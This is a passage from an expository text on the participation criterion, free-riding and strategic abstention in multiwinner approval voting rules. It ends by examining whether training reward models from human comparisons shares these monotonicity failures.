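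According to Bullinger and colleagues, an adapted proof shows that the criterion also fails for rules that start with every candidate on the committee and remove one at a time.

A rule that compares complete committees can also fail the criterion if it doesn't add up points. Phragmén proposed one such rule, now known as max-Phragmén. It charges one dollar for each winner, divides that dollar among the winner's supporters, and elects the committee for which the largest total any voter pays is lowest. Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus give an example with six seats and 18 voters: 13 approve five candidates c₁ to c₅, two approve {a, b}, two approve only a, and one approves only b. The rule elects a and all five c's, and the most any voter pays is 5/13 of a dollar.

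A new voter then joins who approves exactly those six winners. When she shares the load, the old committee's largest voter load is 5/14, or about 0.36. But she can also carry part of the load for a, which frees the {a, b} voters to carry the load for b. A committee of a, b and four of the c's lowers the largest load to 1/3, so it wins. Her vote has replaced one of the candidates she approves with b.

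### The candidate's side of the example

In the first example, c has a seat when there are 17 voters. When an eighteenth voter joins and honestly approves c, c loses the seat to d. This violates support monotonicity, which requires that a candidate never lose its seat because it received extra approvals.

Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus distinguish two ways the extra approvals can arise. Either a new voter joins and approves only candidates who were already winning, or an existing voter adds some of the current winners to her ballot. For each case they define a strong version of the criterion, in which all the candidates with extra support must keep their seats, and a weak version, in which at least one must.

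Three of the nine rules they examined need explaining. Satisfaction approval voting splits each voter's one point equally among the candidates she approves. Minimax approval voting elects the committee whose worst mismatch with any ballot is smallest. Monroe's rule assigns each winner an equal share of the voters and maximises the number of voters who approve their assigned winner.

| Rule | A new voter approves some winners | An existing voter adds some winners |
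|---|---|---|
| AV, satisfaction approval voting | all keep their seats | all keep their seats |
| PAV, Chamberlin–Courant, minimax | all keep their seats | at least one does |
| Sequential PAV, sequential Phragmén, max-Phragmén | at least one does | at least one does |
| Monroe | all may lose | at least one does |

Any rule that satisfies participation also has the property in the first column. Suppose that both of a voter's two approved candidates would win without her. Under participation, voting can't leave her with fewer approved winners, so both must still win when she votes. A rule that lets one of them lose therefore fails participation too, and the 18-voter example shows both failures. The second column concerns what a voter puts on her ballot, and PAV's weaker result there is consistent with the fact that voters can sometimes gain under PAV by leaving out candidates they approve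 of.

Sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén pass the weak version because the new voter's ballot doesn't affect the scores of other candidates until one of hers wins a seat. Either one of her candidates wins before the round in which the first of them would have won without her, or the count reaches that round and her extra support can only help them there. This guarantee doesn't extend to later rounds.

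Whether the strong version matters depends on the committee's purpose. Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus consider the strong version highly desirable for a shortlist of the best individuals, because more support for a candidate already judged to be among the best is no reason to drop that candidate. They think the weak version is enough for a selection that should offer something to everyone, such as the films on a flight. The {a, c} voter still has a, and c's seat goes to a candidate with other supporters.

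Lackner and Skowron add that fair treatment of candidates need not be a concern when the candidates are objects. But a voter who wanted an object to win still has a complaint, because she has an interest in the outcome even though the object does not.

Some kinds of fairness conflict with participation however the rule finds its winners. Perfect representation applies when voters can be divided into k equal groups, each with its own winner whom everyone in the group approves. If any committee allows such a division, the rule must elect one that does. Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus give an example with three seats and candidates 1 to 5, in which 12 voters are divided as follows:

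- two approve {1, 4} and two approve {1, 5};
- three approve {2, 4} and one approves {2, 5};
- two approve {3, 5} and two approve {3}.

The only committee that meets the condition is {1, 2, 3}, with four voters for each winner. If three more voters join and approve {1, 3}, each group must have five members, but candidate 2 has only four supporters. The only committee that qualifies is then {3, 4, 5}. The three new voters get two winners they approve if they stay away, but only one if they vote.

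### When abstaining cannot help

The theorem has several exceptions. The first is that, under sequential Phragmén and the sequential Thiele rules, a voter who approves none of the winners cannot gain by abstaining. Her candidates lost every round even with her support, and her absence weakens them without changing any other candidate's score, so the same candidates win in the same order.

Under a sequential Thiele rule, abstaining also cannot give a rater a committee on which she approves every member if voting doesn't. Suppose only candidates she approves would win without her. If she voted, then in each round her ballot would add the same amount to the score of every remaining candidate she approves and nothing to the others, so the same candidates would win in the same order.

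These two facts explain why the sequential Thiele rules satisfy participation when there are at most two seats. With two seats, a voter could gain only by going from no approved winners to at least one, or from one to two, and the two facts rule out both. They also show that the theorem's gap between 1 and k − 1 is the largest possible for these rules.

MES doesn't protect even the voter who approves none of the winners, because each additional voter reduces everybody's starting money. Bullinger and colleagues show this with five seats and 51 voters:

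- 20 voters approve {x₁, x₂, x₃};
- ten voters approve {y₁, y₂};
- ten voters approve {y₁, y₂, z};
- nine voters approve {z, c};
- two voters approve {c}.

Suppose first that one of the two {c} voters abstains. The other 50 voters start with 1/10 of a dollar each. The x supporters spend all their money on two of their candidates, each paying 1/20 per candidate, and the 20 supporters of y₁ and y₂ do the same. (The paper mistakenly gives this price as 1/10, which doesn't affect the result.) Only the nine {z, c} voters can still pay for z, and together they have 9/10 of a dollar, which is too little. Candidate c has ten supporters with 1/10 each, exactly enough, and wins the fifth seat.

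If the absent voter takes part, everyone starts with 5/51 of a dollar, slightly less than 1/10. The x supporters buy one candidate at 1/20 each, which leaves them about 96 cents between them, too little for a second. The y supporters also buy only one. This time the {y₁, y₂, z} voters still have money, and they put all of it towards z. The nine {z, c} voters pay the rest, 53/918 of a dollar or about 5.8 cents each. Candidate c's 11 supporters then have only about 56 cents (19/34 of a dollar) between them, too little to buy c. The completion step fills the last two seats with another x candidate and the second y candidate.

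The voter who approves only c therefore has no approved winner if she votes and one if she abstains, so her vote makes c lose its seat. Lackner and Skowron had already reported that MES fails support monotonicity for a single candidate when a new voter arrives. When an existing voter adds that candidate to her ballot instead, the number of voters and their starting money stay the same, and MES satisfies the single-candidate condition.

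Nested profiles are another exception. Bullinger and colleagues proved that the sequential Thiele rules, sequential Phragmén and MES all satisfy participation on them. A profile is nested, or laminar, if for any two candidates, either no one approves both or everyone who approves one also approves the other. Separate parties with fixed lists produce such a profile. So would a list of principles if everyone who accepts a strict version of a principle also accepts the looser one.

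In a nested profile, the candidates form trees in which one candidate sits above another if it has all of the other's supporters and more. The rules can always elect a candidate before the ones below it, and a purchase or discount in one tree doesn't affect the supporters in another. An extra ballot can therefore move the candidates it approves earlier in the order of election without reordering the rest.

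For MES, suppose that m of the n voters, including the new voter, belong to her tree. Together they start with km/n, compared with k(m − 1)/(n − 1) without her. Adding her therefore never reduces her own tree's starting money, but it does reduce that of the other trees.

The condition is strict. The 18-voter profile violates it because a and b share four supporters and each has five others. Even one voter with an unusual combination of approvals can violate it in a profile that would otherwise qualify.

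The last exception is ballot-size-weighted approval voting, a class of rules that give each approved candidate a number of points that depends only on how many candidates the voter approved. AV and satisfaction approval voting are both in this class. As under AV, electing the winners one at a time gives the same result as finding the best committee at once. Because these are scoring rules, even groups can't gain by abstaining. Bullinger and colleagues add that no other sequential scoring rule satisfies participation, as long as a committee always gets some points from a voter who approves at least one of its members.

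Rules that are safe in this way meet none of the proportionality guarantees. Suppose that two voters approve {a₁, a₂, a₃}, one approves {b₁, b₂, b₃}, and there are three seats. All the ballots have the same size, so under any weighting each a gets twice as many points as each b, and the a's win every seat. The third voter is a large enough group on her own to deserve a seat under justified representation, the weakest of the three conditions introduced earlier, but none of her candidates is elected.

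A designer might still want to fill seats one at a time for speed. Dong and Lederer (2023), in *Characterizations of Sequential Valuation Rules*, studied rules under which a committee can grow without anyone losing a place. They also required consistency, meaning that if two separate electorates would both add the same candidates to a given committee, the combined electorate should add exactly those candidates.

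Dong and Lederer proved that only one family of rules satisfies this consistency requirement together with a few basic conditions, such as equal treatment of voters and candidates. In these rules, the points each voter gives a committee depend on the size of her ballot, the size of the committee and the number of members she approves. At each step, the rule adds the candidate that raises the total points most. The family is slightly wider than the sequential scoring rules that Bullinger and colleagues consider, so the two results don't combine into a single impossibility result. Sequential Phragmén is not in the family because it fails the consistency requirement.

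### Can a voter work out that she should abstain?

Bullinger and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a voter can gain by abstaining is NP-hard under MES, sequential Phragmén and every sequential Thiele rule except AV. They conclude that a voter who would gain may be unable to tell that she would, even if she knows how everyone else will vote. This would help defend sequential rules, but it depends on how ties are handled in the definition of the problem.

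In this setting, a rule returns every committee that some way of breaking ties could produce. The proof for sequential PAV uses this to encode a hard network problem as an election. Each point of the network becomes a candidate, and the ballots make these candidates tie at the start. Different ways of breaking the ties elect different sets of points to the first few seats. The election then continues with the four-candidate pattern from the 18-voter example. A certain voter gains by abstaining only if some way of breaking the ties elects a set of the required size in which no two points are connected. Deciding whether a network contains such a set is NP-hard, so the difficulty comes from the enormous number of possible tie-breaks.

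When one tie-breaking order is announced in advance, an election produces one committee. A voter who knows all the other ballots can then run the count with and without her ballot and compare the results. This takes little work because sequential rules are quick to compute. Bullinger and colleagues state that their findings, except for the hardness results, also hold under a fixed tie-breaking order.

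The same shortcut works without an announced order if neither count has a tie for a seat, as in the 35-voter profile. If the organisers break ties by lot, a voter can repeat both counts with many random tie-breaks to estimate her chances, although she might miss a rare favourable case.

Planning can be harder for a group than for a single voter. Bullinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén with a fixed tie-breaking order, it is NP-hard to decide whether adding or removing a given number of approvals could change the result. This is a worst-case result, and the search is easy for some groups. The eight {a, c} voters in the 35-voter profile have identical ballots, so they only need to check what happens if one of them abstains, then two, and so on up to eight. Like a single voter, they have a short calculation to do once they know the other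 ballots, but it is difficult to get that information before the vote.

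## Dropping some approvals instead of abstaining

A voter can withhold approvals by staying away, handing in a blank ballot, or leaving out some of the candidates she approves. The participation criterion covers only staying away. PAV meets it, but a voter can still gain under PAV by leaving candidates out. The same is true of almost any rule that gives minorities even a minimal guarantee of seats.

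### Blank ballots

A blank ballot has the same effect as abstaining under every Thiele rule, including PAV, and under their sequential versions. This also holds for sequential Phragmén, where a voter who approves nobody earns money but never spends it.

Under MES, a blank ballot counts towards n, so it lowers every voter's starting budget of k/n. In the earlier example with five seats and 51 voters, a voter who approves only c gets c elected by abstaining, because c's ten other supporters then have exactly the dollar they need. If she submits a blank ballot instead, those ten have only 50/51 of a dollar and c loses, as it does with her honest ballot.

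Bullinger and colleagues require every ballot to contain at least one candidate, so they don't have to decide whether blank ballots count, but anyone who runs MES in practice does. Discarding blank ballots before computing the budgets again makes submitting one equivalent to abstaining.

Under rules such as sequential PAV, where submitting an empty ballot has the same effect as abstaining, a voter who gains by abstaining would gain just as much by dropping all her approvals. But a voter can sometimes gain by dropping only a few approvals when dropping all of them would achieve nothing.

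### Free-riding under PAV

Peters gives a small example with three seats and five voters. Three voters approve {a, b, c} and two approve {a, b, d}. The table shows what happens when one of the {a, b, d} voters changes her ballot. The other two possible committees never win.

| Her ballot | PAV score of {a, b, c} | PAV score of {a, b, d} | Winners she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, d} (honest) | 8.5 | 8.17 | 2 |
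| none, or blank | 7 | 6.33 | 2 |
| {a, d} | 8 | 7.83 | 2 |
| {d} | 7 | 7.33 | 3 |

Everybody approves a and b, so both win, and c and d compete for the last seat. Each of c's three supporters already has two winners, so each adds a third of a point, for a total of one point. The two supporters of d add only two-thirds of a point. If one of them approves d alone, PAV counts her approval in full because her ballot contains no winners yet. That gives d 1.33 points and the seat, and she still gets a and b because the other voters support them.

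Voting theorists call this free-riding, sometimes "Hylland free-riding" after Aanund Hylland, who wrote about it in 1992. Sequential PAV, sequential Phragmén and MES are also vulnerable to it. In this profile, each elects c if she votes honestly and d if she approves only d.

The participation theorem doesn't rule this out, as a small extension of its proof shows. Suppose a changed ballot replaces the winning committee W with W′. W had at least as many points as W′ before the change and no more than W′ after it, so the change took at least as many points from W as from W′. Abstaining removes all the points the voter gave, so it can replace W with W′ only if she gave W at least as many points as W′, which is the participation theorem. Dropping only a and b, however, takes 1.5 points from {a, b, c} and 5/6 from {a, b, d}, which is enough to reverse the result in her favour.

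Free-riding works only while others keep voting for the popular candidates. If all five voters drop a and b, three ballots approve only c and two approve only d. PAV then elects c and d, and a takes the last seat on a tie-break. Candidate b loses although every voter likes it, and the number of winners each voter likes, summed over the voters, falls from 13 to 10.

### Dropping an approval under a sequential rule

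In the 18-voter profile, sequential PAV elects {a, b, d} if everybody votes honestly. A voter who approves a and c can get {a, b, c} instead, either by abstaining or by approving only c. If she approves only c, b wins the first seat by 9 points to 8, c wins the second with 8 points against 6 each for a and d, and a beats d for the last seat by 4.5 to 4. Sequential Phragmén and MES also elect this committee.

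Approving only a would not help her, because her approval of a is what hurts her. Approving only c is a better tactic than abstaining, because it gives c a two-point lead for the second seat instead of a one-point lead. A voter who understands the rule therefore has little reason to abstain.

### Peters's impossibility theorem

PAV shows that a proportional rule can satisfy participation. Peters proved that the same is not true of resistance to dropped approvals, even with very weak versions of the conditions:

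- Proportionality: suppose that any two voters have either identical ballots or no approved candidate in common. If at least n/k voters approve c and nobody else, c must win.
- Resistance to dropped approvals: a voter who leaves out candidates never keeps all the approved winners she would have had and gains another.
- Weak efficiency: if at least k candidates have an approval, nobody without one wins.

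No rule meets all three if there are at least three seats and more candidates than seats, and the number of voters is divisible by k. This covers every rule that elects a single committee from approval ballots, whether it fills seats in order or compares complete committees.

Peters started with three voters, three seats and four candidates. Peters excludes ballots that approve everybody or nobody, which leaves each voter 14 possible ballots. That makes 2,744 profiles, and a rule must choose one of four committees for each. The number of possible rules has more than 1,500 digits, so no computer could check them one by one.

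Peters instead used a SAT solver, as Brandt and colleagues did for the no-show paradox. The formula has a variable for each profile and committee, which is true if the rule elects that committee in that profile. It requires exactly one committee per profile, allows only proportional committees, and forbids every pair of choices that would reward a dropped approval. The solver found that no rule satisfies the formula. Another program then reduced the formula to a small set of clauses that still contradict one another, and Peters turned these into a human-readable proof.

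With three voters and three seats, n/k is 1, so one voter can secure a candidate by approving it alone, provided that nobody else approves it. The proof begins like this:

1. The ballots are {a, b}, {c} and {d}. Candidates c and d must win. The last seat goes to a or b, and since these two play the same role, suppose that it goes to a.
2. The second voter now approves {a, c}. Peters shows that d must still win. If a and c did not both win as well, the second voter could get both by dropping a, which restores the ballots from step 1. The committee is therefore still {a, c, d}.
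3. The first voter now drops a and approves only b. Candidates b and d must win. If a took the last seat, the first voter would have gained b by dropping a and kept a as well. So c takes it.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 with other candidates leads through the following profiles, each of which determines the next:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {c} | {d} | {a, c, d} |
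| {b} | {a, c} | {d} | {b, c, d} |
| {b} | {a} | {c, d} | {a, b, d} |
| {b} | {a, d} | {c} | {a, b, c} |
| {b} | {d} | {a, c} | {b, c, d} |
| {b} | {c, d} | {a} | {a, b, d} |
| {b} | {c} | {a, d} | {a, b, c} |

If the first voter in the last row also approves a, the committee must still be {a, b, c}, because otherwise she would gain by dropping a. The third voter approves a and d but gets only a. If she drops a, the ballots match those in the first row, where {a, c, d} wins and gives her both a and d. A voter can therefore still gain by dropping an approval.

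Peters extends this case to larger elections by copying voters, adding voters who each bring their own candidate, and adding candidates nobody approves. Only the last step requires weak efficiency.

The impossibility result requires k to divide n. For some small electorates where it doesn't, the solver found rules that meet all three conditions. Suppose the proportionality condition is slightly stronger, so that c must win whenever more than n/(k + 1) voters approve c alone, whatever the other ballots are. Then no rule can meet the three conditions once there are at least k² voters (100 for a ten-seat committee), whether or not k divides n.

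The conflict may also disappear if the candidates lie along a line and every voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. Peters's computer search found no contradiction for small elections of this kind, but nobody had yet found a general rule that works for them. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) reports that strategyproofness still conflicts with minimal requirements for representation when people vote for whole parties.

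AV avoids the problem by giving up proportionality, as when it left d without a seat in the nine-voter profile. Under AV, dropping approval of a candidate lowers only that candidate's count, so a voter acting alone can't gain from it.

She can still help another voter by dropping an approval. Suppose that there is one seat, that three voters approve {a, b}, {a} and {b}, and that ties are broken alphabetically, so a wins. If the first voter drops a, b wins, which helps the third voter and leaves the first no worse off, since she likes a and b equally. Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024) proved in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* that, when at least two candidates must lose, no reasonable rule can prevent every case in which a group of voters misreports its approvals to help one of the group without harming the others. A rule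 is reasonable in this sense if it elects a committee whenever all voters approve exactly its members.

Peters's theorem guarantees only that there is some profile in which a voter gains by dropping an approval. It doesn't show how common such profiles are, or whether a voter could recognise one.

### The risk of dropping an approval

A voter who drops a candidate is betting that it will win without her approval. Under exact PAV, her only risk is that it loses. Suppose she drops p and p wins either way. Let x be the number of winners she approves of if she votes honestly, and x′ the number if she drops p, still counting p. Dropping p means her ballot counts one fewer winner on each committee, which takes 1/x points from the first committee and 1/x′ from the second. The second committee can win only if the first loses at least as many points as it does, so 1/x ≥ 1/x′, and x′ is at least as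 large as x.

Sequential PAV gives no such assurance. Suppose there are four seats and 17 voters, all of whom approve p. Four of them also approve a and b, four a and c, four b and d, four c and d, and one b. If everyone votes honestly, the rule elects p, b, c and a, in that order, and each voter who approves p, a and c gets all three.

Suppose one of these voters drops p. Candidate p still wins the first seat, with 16 approvals. For the second seat, her ballot counts in full while everyone else's counts half, which lifts a and c from 4 points to 4.5, level with b. The tie-break gives the seat to a. Candidate d then wins the third seat with 4 points, against 3.83 for b and 3.5 for c, and b takes the last one. The voter was right that p would win without her, but c has lost its seat, so she has two winners instead of three. Her extra weight helped a win the second seat, which hurt c for the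 same reason as in the 18-voter profile.

*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies this kind of risk in a related setting. Voters make a series of separate decisions, each with its own options, as the members of a sports club might over a year, instead of electing one committee. A free-rider votes against an option that she likes and that wins anyway, so that the rule counts her as less satisfied and gives her more weight in other decisions.

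In a simple case, four voters make two decisions under sequential PAV. All four want *a* in the first. In the second, voters 1 and 2 want *b* and voters 3 and 4 want *a*, so honest votes tie and the tie-break picks *a*. If voter 1 instead opposes *a* in the first decision, *a* still wins by three votes to one. Her vote then counts in full in the second decision while the others each count half, so *b* wins by 1.5 to 1 and she gets the outcome she wants in both decisions.

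Lackner and colleagues proved that free-riding can succeed in this setting under every Thiele rule except the one that decides each issue by simple approval count, which corresponds to AV. They also proved that, with the same exception, free-riding can leave the voter worse off under every sequential Thiele rule. In their simulations, free-riders gained more often than they lost, but the risk of losing was still significant. This is evidence against the common intuition that free-riding is safe. The frequencies may differ for a committee, because a dropped candidate competes with all the others for the same seats, while a popular option in a separate decision has to beat only its own rivals.

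A voter could try to avoid the risk by calculating the result in advance. Lackner and colleagues proved that deciding whether any profitable free-ride exists is NP-complete for sequential PAV, even if the voter knows every ballot. Any single plan is quick to check, but each additional decision can double the number of plans. For one committee, however, a voter who approves ten candidates has only 1,023 ways to drop some or all of them, and a computer can run a sequential count for each. As with abstaining, learning how the others will vote is harder.

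Simulated voters also behave differently when they lack that information. In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) trained artificial agents, through trial and error, to vote. With complete information, the agents learned to manipulate elections. Under uncertainty, they settled on simple cutoff strategies, approving the candidates they valued above some threshold. The results were stable and fair but often not the best possible for the group as a whole.

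A voter's attitude to risk may also depend on whether they already have representation. According to *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, voters with no representation are more likely to manipulate, because those with some may fear losing it. This makes dropped approvals less of a problem, because under PAV and its sequential version, only voters who already approve of a winner can gain by dropping candidates. A voter who approves none of the winners would only weaken candidates who were already losing.

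### How many ballots a voter has to know

In *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Sinay and Gonen (2026) asked how much a cautious voter must know before she would drop an approval under exact PAV. She knows some of the other ballots and nothing about the rest. She drops a candidate only if this is safe, meaning that she keeps every approved winner she would otherwise have had, whatever the unknown ballots contain. She must also gain an approved winner for at least one possible set of unknown ballots.

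Sinay and Gonen proved two bounds:

- Knowing n/k other ballots, rounded up, can be enough for a safe and profitable drop.
- Knowing at most ⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ − 1 ballots is never enough. (The brackets mean rounding down.)

Suppose 100 voters are filling ten seats under proportional approval voting (PAV). One voter approves p and q, and she knows that ten others approve only p. PAV guarantees a seat to a group that approves only the same candidate if it has at least n/k members, where n is the number of voters and k the number of seats. Here n/k is ten, so p will win whatever anyone else does. If she approves both candidates, her ballot adds only half a point to the committee's score for electing q, because she already has p. If she approves q alone, it adds a full point, so dropping p can only help q.

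The extra half-point matters if the race is close. Suppose the other 89 voters all approve p and the same eight other candidates, and all nine have won seats. Of these voters, 41 also approve q and 48 approve a rival, z. Either candidate would be a tenth winner for the voters who approve it, so each of their approvals adds 1/10 of a point. If our voter is honest, z beats q for the last seat by 4.8 points to 4.6. If she drops p, q wins by 5.1 to 4.8.

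Now suppose she knows only that eight other voters approve p alone. The remaining 91 might all approve q and the same eight further candidates, and 81 of them might also approve z. Those nine candidates win, leaving p and z to compete for the last seat. Candidate z has 8.1 points. If she votes honestly, p has 8.5 points and wins, but if she drops p, it has only 8 and loses. Dropping p would remove a winner she approves of and gain her nothing, because q wins either way.

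Nine ballots fall between the two bounds. To defeat nine known supporters in the same way, 91 of the remaining voters would have to approve z, but only 90 remain. The lower bound can't be raised in general, because Sinay and Gonen give a case with six voters and two seats in which two known ballots are enough for a safe and profitable drop, while the bound rules out only one.

Sinay and Gonen conclude that anyone with reliable information about roughly a tenth of the voters can safely manipulate the election of a ten-seat committee, and that this share shrinks as committees grow. That is too strong as a general statement, because the proof requires ten voters who all approve the same candidate and nobody else, and ten ballots picked at random will seldom look like that. However, their standard of safety is strict, so a voter who would accept a small chance of losing p might drop that approval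 with much less information.

### Trading proportionality for robustness

Sinay and Gonen also propose d-Regressive Proportional Approval Voting (d-RPAV), a family of Thiele rules in which a voter's j-th approved winner is worth d/(j + d − 1) points. With d = 1, this is PAV. With d = 2, the values are 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. As d grows, every value approaches 1 and the rule approaches AV.

Free-riding benefits a voter because her later winners count for less than her first, so she gains less from it when the values decline more slowly. In Peters's five-voter example, approving only d produces a tie under d-RPAV with parameter 2, and alphabetical tie-breaking keeps c on the committee. With parameter 3, c wins outright.

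The price is a weaker guarantee for minorities. To be sure of justified representation under d-RPAV, a group must be d times as large as under PAV. In return, a voter who knows at most ⌊dn/(k + 2d − 1)⌋ − 1 ballots never has a safe and profitable drop. For 100 voters and ten seats, the formulas give these numbers:

| Parameter d | Value of a second winner | Smallest group with a guarantee | Known ballots that are never enough |
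|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PAV) | 1/2 | 10 voters | up to 8 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 20 voters | up to 14 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 30 voters | up to 19 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 50 voters | up to 25 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 100 voters | up to 33 |

The first step looks like the best trade-off. Raising d from 1 to 2 doubles the size a group needs to be guaranteed a seat and raises the safe level of knowledge from eight ballots to 14. Each later step increases the required group size by the same number of voters but raises the safe level by less. At d = 10, the guarantee applies only when all 100 voters approve the same candidate, so it no longer protects minorities. The safe level never rises above half the electorate, however large d becomes. Sinay and Gonen suspect that no reasonable rule except AV can do better, but they have not proved it, and they don't know whether another family of rules would offer a better trade-off.

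Like PAV, d-RPAV satisfies participation but is NP-hard to compute. Filling its seats one at a time would again let raters gain by abstaining.

Less is known about how much information a voter needs to manipulate the fast proportional rules safely. Sinay and Gonen leave this question open for sequential Phragmén and MES. They cite work by Ai and Tao, also from 2026, in which knowing a single ballot is enough for safe manipulation under a version of MES, though under somewhat different assumptions about voters and rules.

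## Whether training a reward model works like a committee election

Unlike the rules examined so far, which use ballots to elect a committee, ordinary reward-model training turns raters' judgements into a score for every possible response. It has no seats to fill, and no later choice depends on an earlier winner. But it still settles disagreements between raters. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules, whether or not the developer thinks of training as a vote. A rater could therefore still get a better result by abstaining, though not for the reason that applies to sequential PAV.

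### Fitting all the judgements at once

*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) writes the training objective as a sum of losses, one for each judgement, plus a penalty that discourages extreme model weights and can be zero. The goal of training is to find the weights with the smallest total. PAV has the same structure, except that it maximises points instead of minimising losses, so the subtraction proof for scoring rules also applies to training a reward model.

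Choose any rater. For each possible setting of the weights, let H be the total loss on her judgements, and let R be the penalty plus the losses on everybody else's. Suppose that training produces the weights w with her data and w′ without it. Then

1. R(w) + H(w) ≤ R(w′) + H(w′), because w has the smallest total on the full data;
2. R(w′) ≤ R(w), because w′ has the smallest total on the data that remain;
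3. H(w) ≤ H(w′), which follows from adding the first two lines and cancelling R.

The model therefore fits a rater's judgements at least as well when she submits them as when she doesn't. This holds for any kind of model, including a neural network, and for groups of raters as well as individuals.

If she submits a single comparison, the third line means that it can't reduce the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, because the loss on one comparison shrinks only when that lead grows. Bareilles and colleagues prove a similar result for a model at a local minimum, where small changes to the weights only make the fit worse. Under mild conditions, counting a comparison slightly more never reduces the chosen response's lead. This result is closer to practice, because nobody can be sure that training a large network has found the best weights overall.

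Like the proof for PAV, the general argument requires an exact optimum, and a small error in the search can outweigh one rater's data. Suppose 100,000 comparisons have an average loss of 0.5, or 50,000 in total. If training stops within 0.1% of the minimum, the remaining gap can be as large as 50. A rater with 50 comparisons adds only about 35 to the total even if the model is guessing on all of them, so the guarantee no longer protects her.

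The weight of the penalty must also stay the same when a rater joins. Training code often averages the losses instead of adding them, which makes the penalty count for more, relative to each judgement, as the data grow. Suppose a reward model has a single parameter θ, gives each response a reward of θx, where x is a feature of the response, and has a penalty of 0.05θ². One rater has preferred a response with x = 1 to one with x = 0, which gives a θ of about 1.63. A second rater prefers a response with x = 3 to one with x = 0. If the code adds the losses, θ rises to 1.71 and the second rater's loss falls. If it averages them, θ drops to 1.33 and her loss rises from about 0.007 to 0.019. The effect is tiny here, but it has the same cause as one of the failures of MES, where each additional voter changes everybody's starting budget.

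### When a better fit gives a worse result

PAV's points match a voter's own view of the result fairly well, because they rise with the number of winners she approves. A rater's loss is a poorer guide to what she wants. The following constructed example uses the same kind of one-feature model, this time without a penalty. The feature x could be a response's length. There are two prompts with two responses each:

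- for the first prompt, A has x = 0 and B has x = 1;
- for the second prompt, C has x = 0 and D has x = 5.

Three earlier judgements favour A over B and two favour B over A. Nobody has compared C with D. Training gives a θ of about −0.41, so A scores higher than B. A new rater prefers A to B and D to C. The table shows what happens if she submits neither judgement, both, or only the first. The last column is the loss on both of her opinions, whether or not she submits them.

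| Judgements she submits | θ | A's lead over B | D's lead over C | Loss on her two opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.41 | 0.41 | −2.03 | 2.66 |
| A over B, D over C | 0.21 | −0.21 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| A over B only | −0.69 | 0.69 | −3.47 | 3.90 |

If she honestly submits both judgements, B overtakes A, but her loss falls by more than half because the fit to her second judgement improves by much more than the fit to her first worsens. If she leaves out only the second judgement, A stays ahead by a wider margin than if she had abstained. As with dropped approvals under PAV, she does better by withholding part of her feedback than by withholding all of it, if A against B is the comparison she cares about.

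She might not see it that way, since one of her two preferences is satisfied whether or not she takes part. A third prompt removes this doubt. Suppose she also prefers E, with x = 0, to F, with x = 1, and nobody else has compared them. If she abstains, θ is still −0.41, and the model ranks two of her three pairs as she would. If she submits all three judgements, θ is about 0.13 and the model ranks only D and C as she would, though her total loss still falls from 3.17 to 1.94.

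Training in this example compares all possible values of θ at once, rather than in sequence, and finds the best one both times. The problem comes from the weight that all the responses share. The model can reward length everywhere or penalize it everywhere, so her opinion about a very long response changes the score of a slightly long one. If each response had its own score, her judgement about C and D would not affect A and B.

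Shared weights can even override a unanimous preference. If every rater preferred A to B and D to C, and nobody had any other views, θ would be about 0.40 and B would still beat A, partly because a one-feature model can't satisfy both preferences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen even when the model could satisfy every unanimous preference. It studies models whose reward is a weighted sum of several features, and assumes that each rater's ranking comes from some choice of weights. Any one rater's weights then agree with every unanimous preference. Even so, fitting the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, sometimes ranks a response below one that every rater likes less. The paper also proposes a rule that respects unanimity. The subtraction argument doesn't cover this rule, because the rule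 uses Copeland scores, which count majority victories, instead of a sum of losses.

One honest comparison can also hurt the response it favours. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features. Response a has the features (1, 0), b has (2, 0) and c has (0, 1). A rater says that she prefers a to b. Since b has more of the first feature, training lowers that feature's weight, which reduces the scores of both a and b. The score of c doesn't change, so c may overtake a even though the rater compared only a and b. Fageot and colleagues remark that a rater in this position might want to withdraw her truthful data.

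Bareilles and colleagues also looked for models in which this can't happen. A model with a separate score for each response is safe, but it can't score a response that nobody has compared. Some models that can generalise are also safe, such as one that adds a score for a video's channel to a score for the video itself. When features are chosen at random, a model is likely to be safe if there are many features per response, but rarely safe if the responses greatly outnumber the features. A language model can write far more responses than it has features, and the researchers consider it highly unlikely that any method for training one on comparisons is safe in this sense.

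Their experiments are consistent with that. They trained six versions of Meta's Llama models with direct preference optimisation, a method that fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. After individual training steps, the chosen response's score sometimes fell and the rejected one's sometimes rose. This confirms that the effect occurs in real networks, but not that any rater ended up with a worse model. Testing that would require retraining the model without the rater's data and comparing the two results.

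Richer features would make the responses less dependent on one another, but they can also increase part of a reward model's loss. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split the model's excess loss into two parts. One part comes from features too coarse to tell responses apart, and it shrinks as the features get finer. The other comes from the majority cycles behind Moulin's theorem, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. No single set of scores can reproduce a cycle, and finer features expose more of them. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A developer who wants the best fit may therefore have a reason to keep some dependence between responses.

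### Borda counts and majority labels

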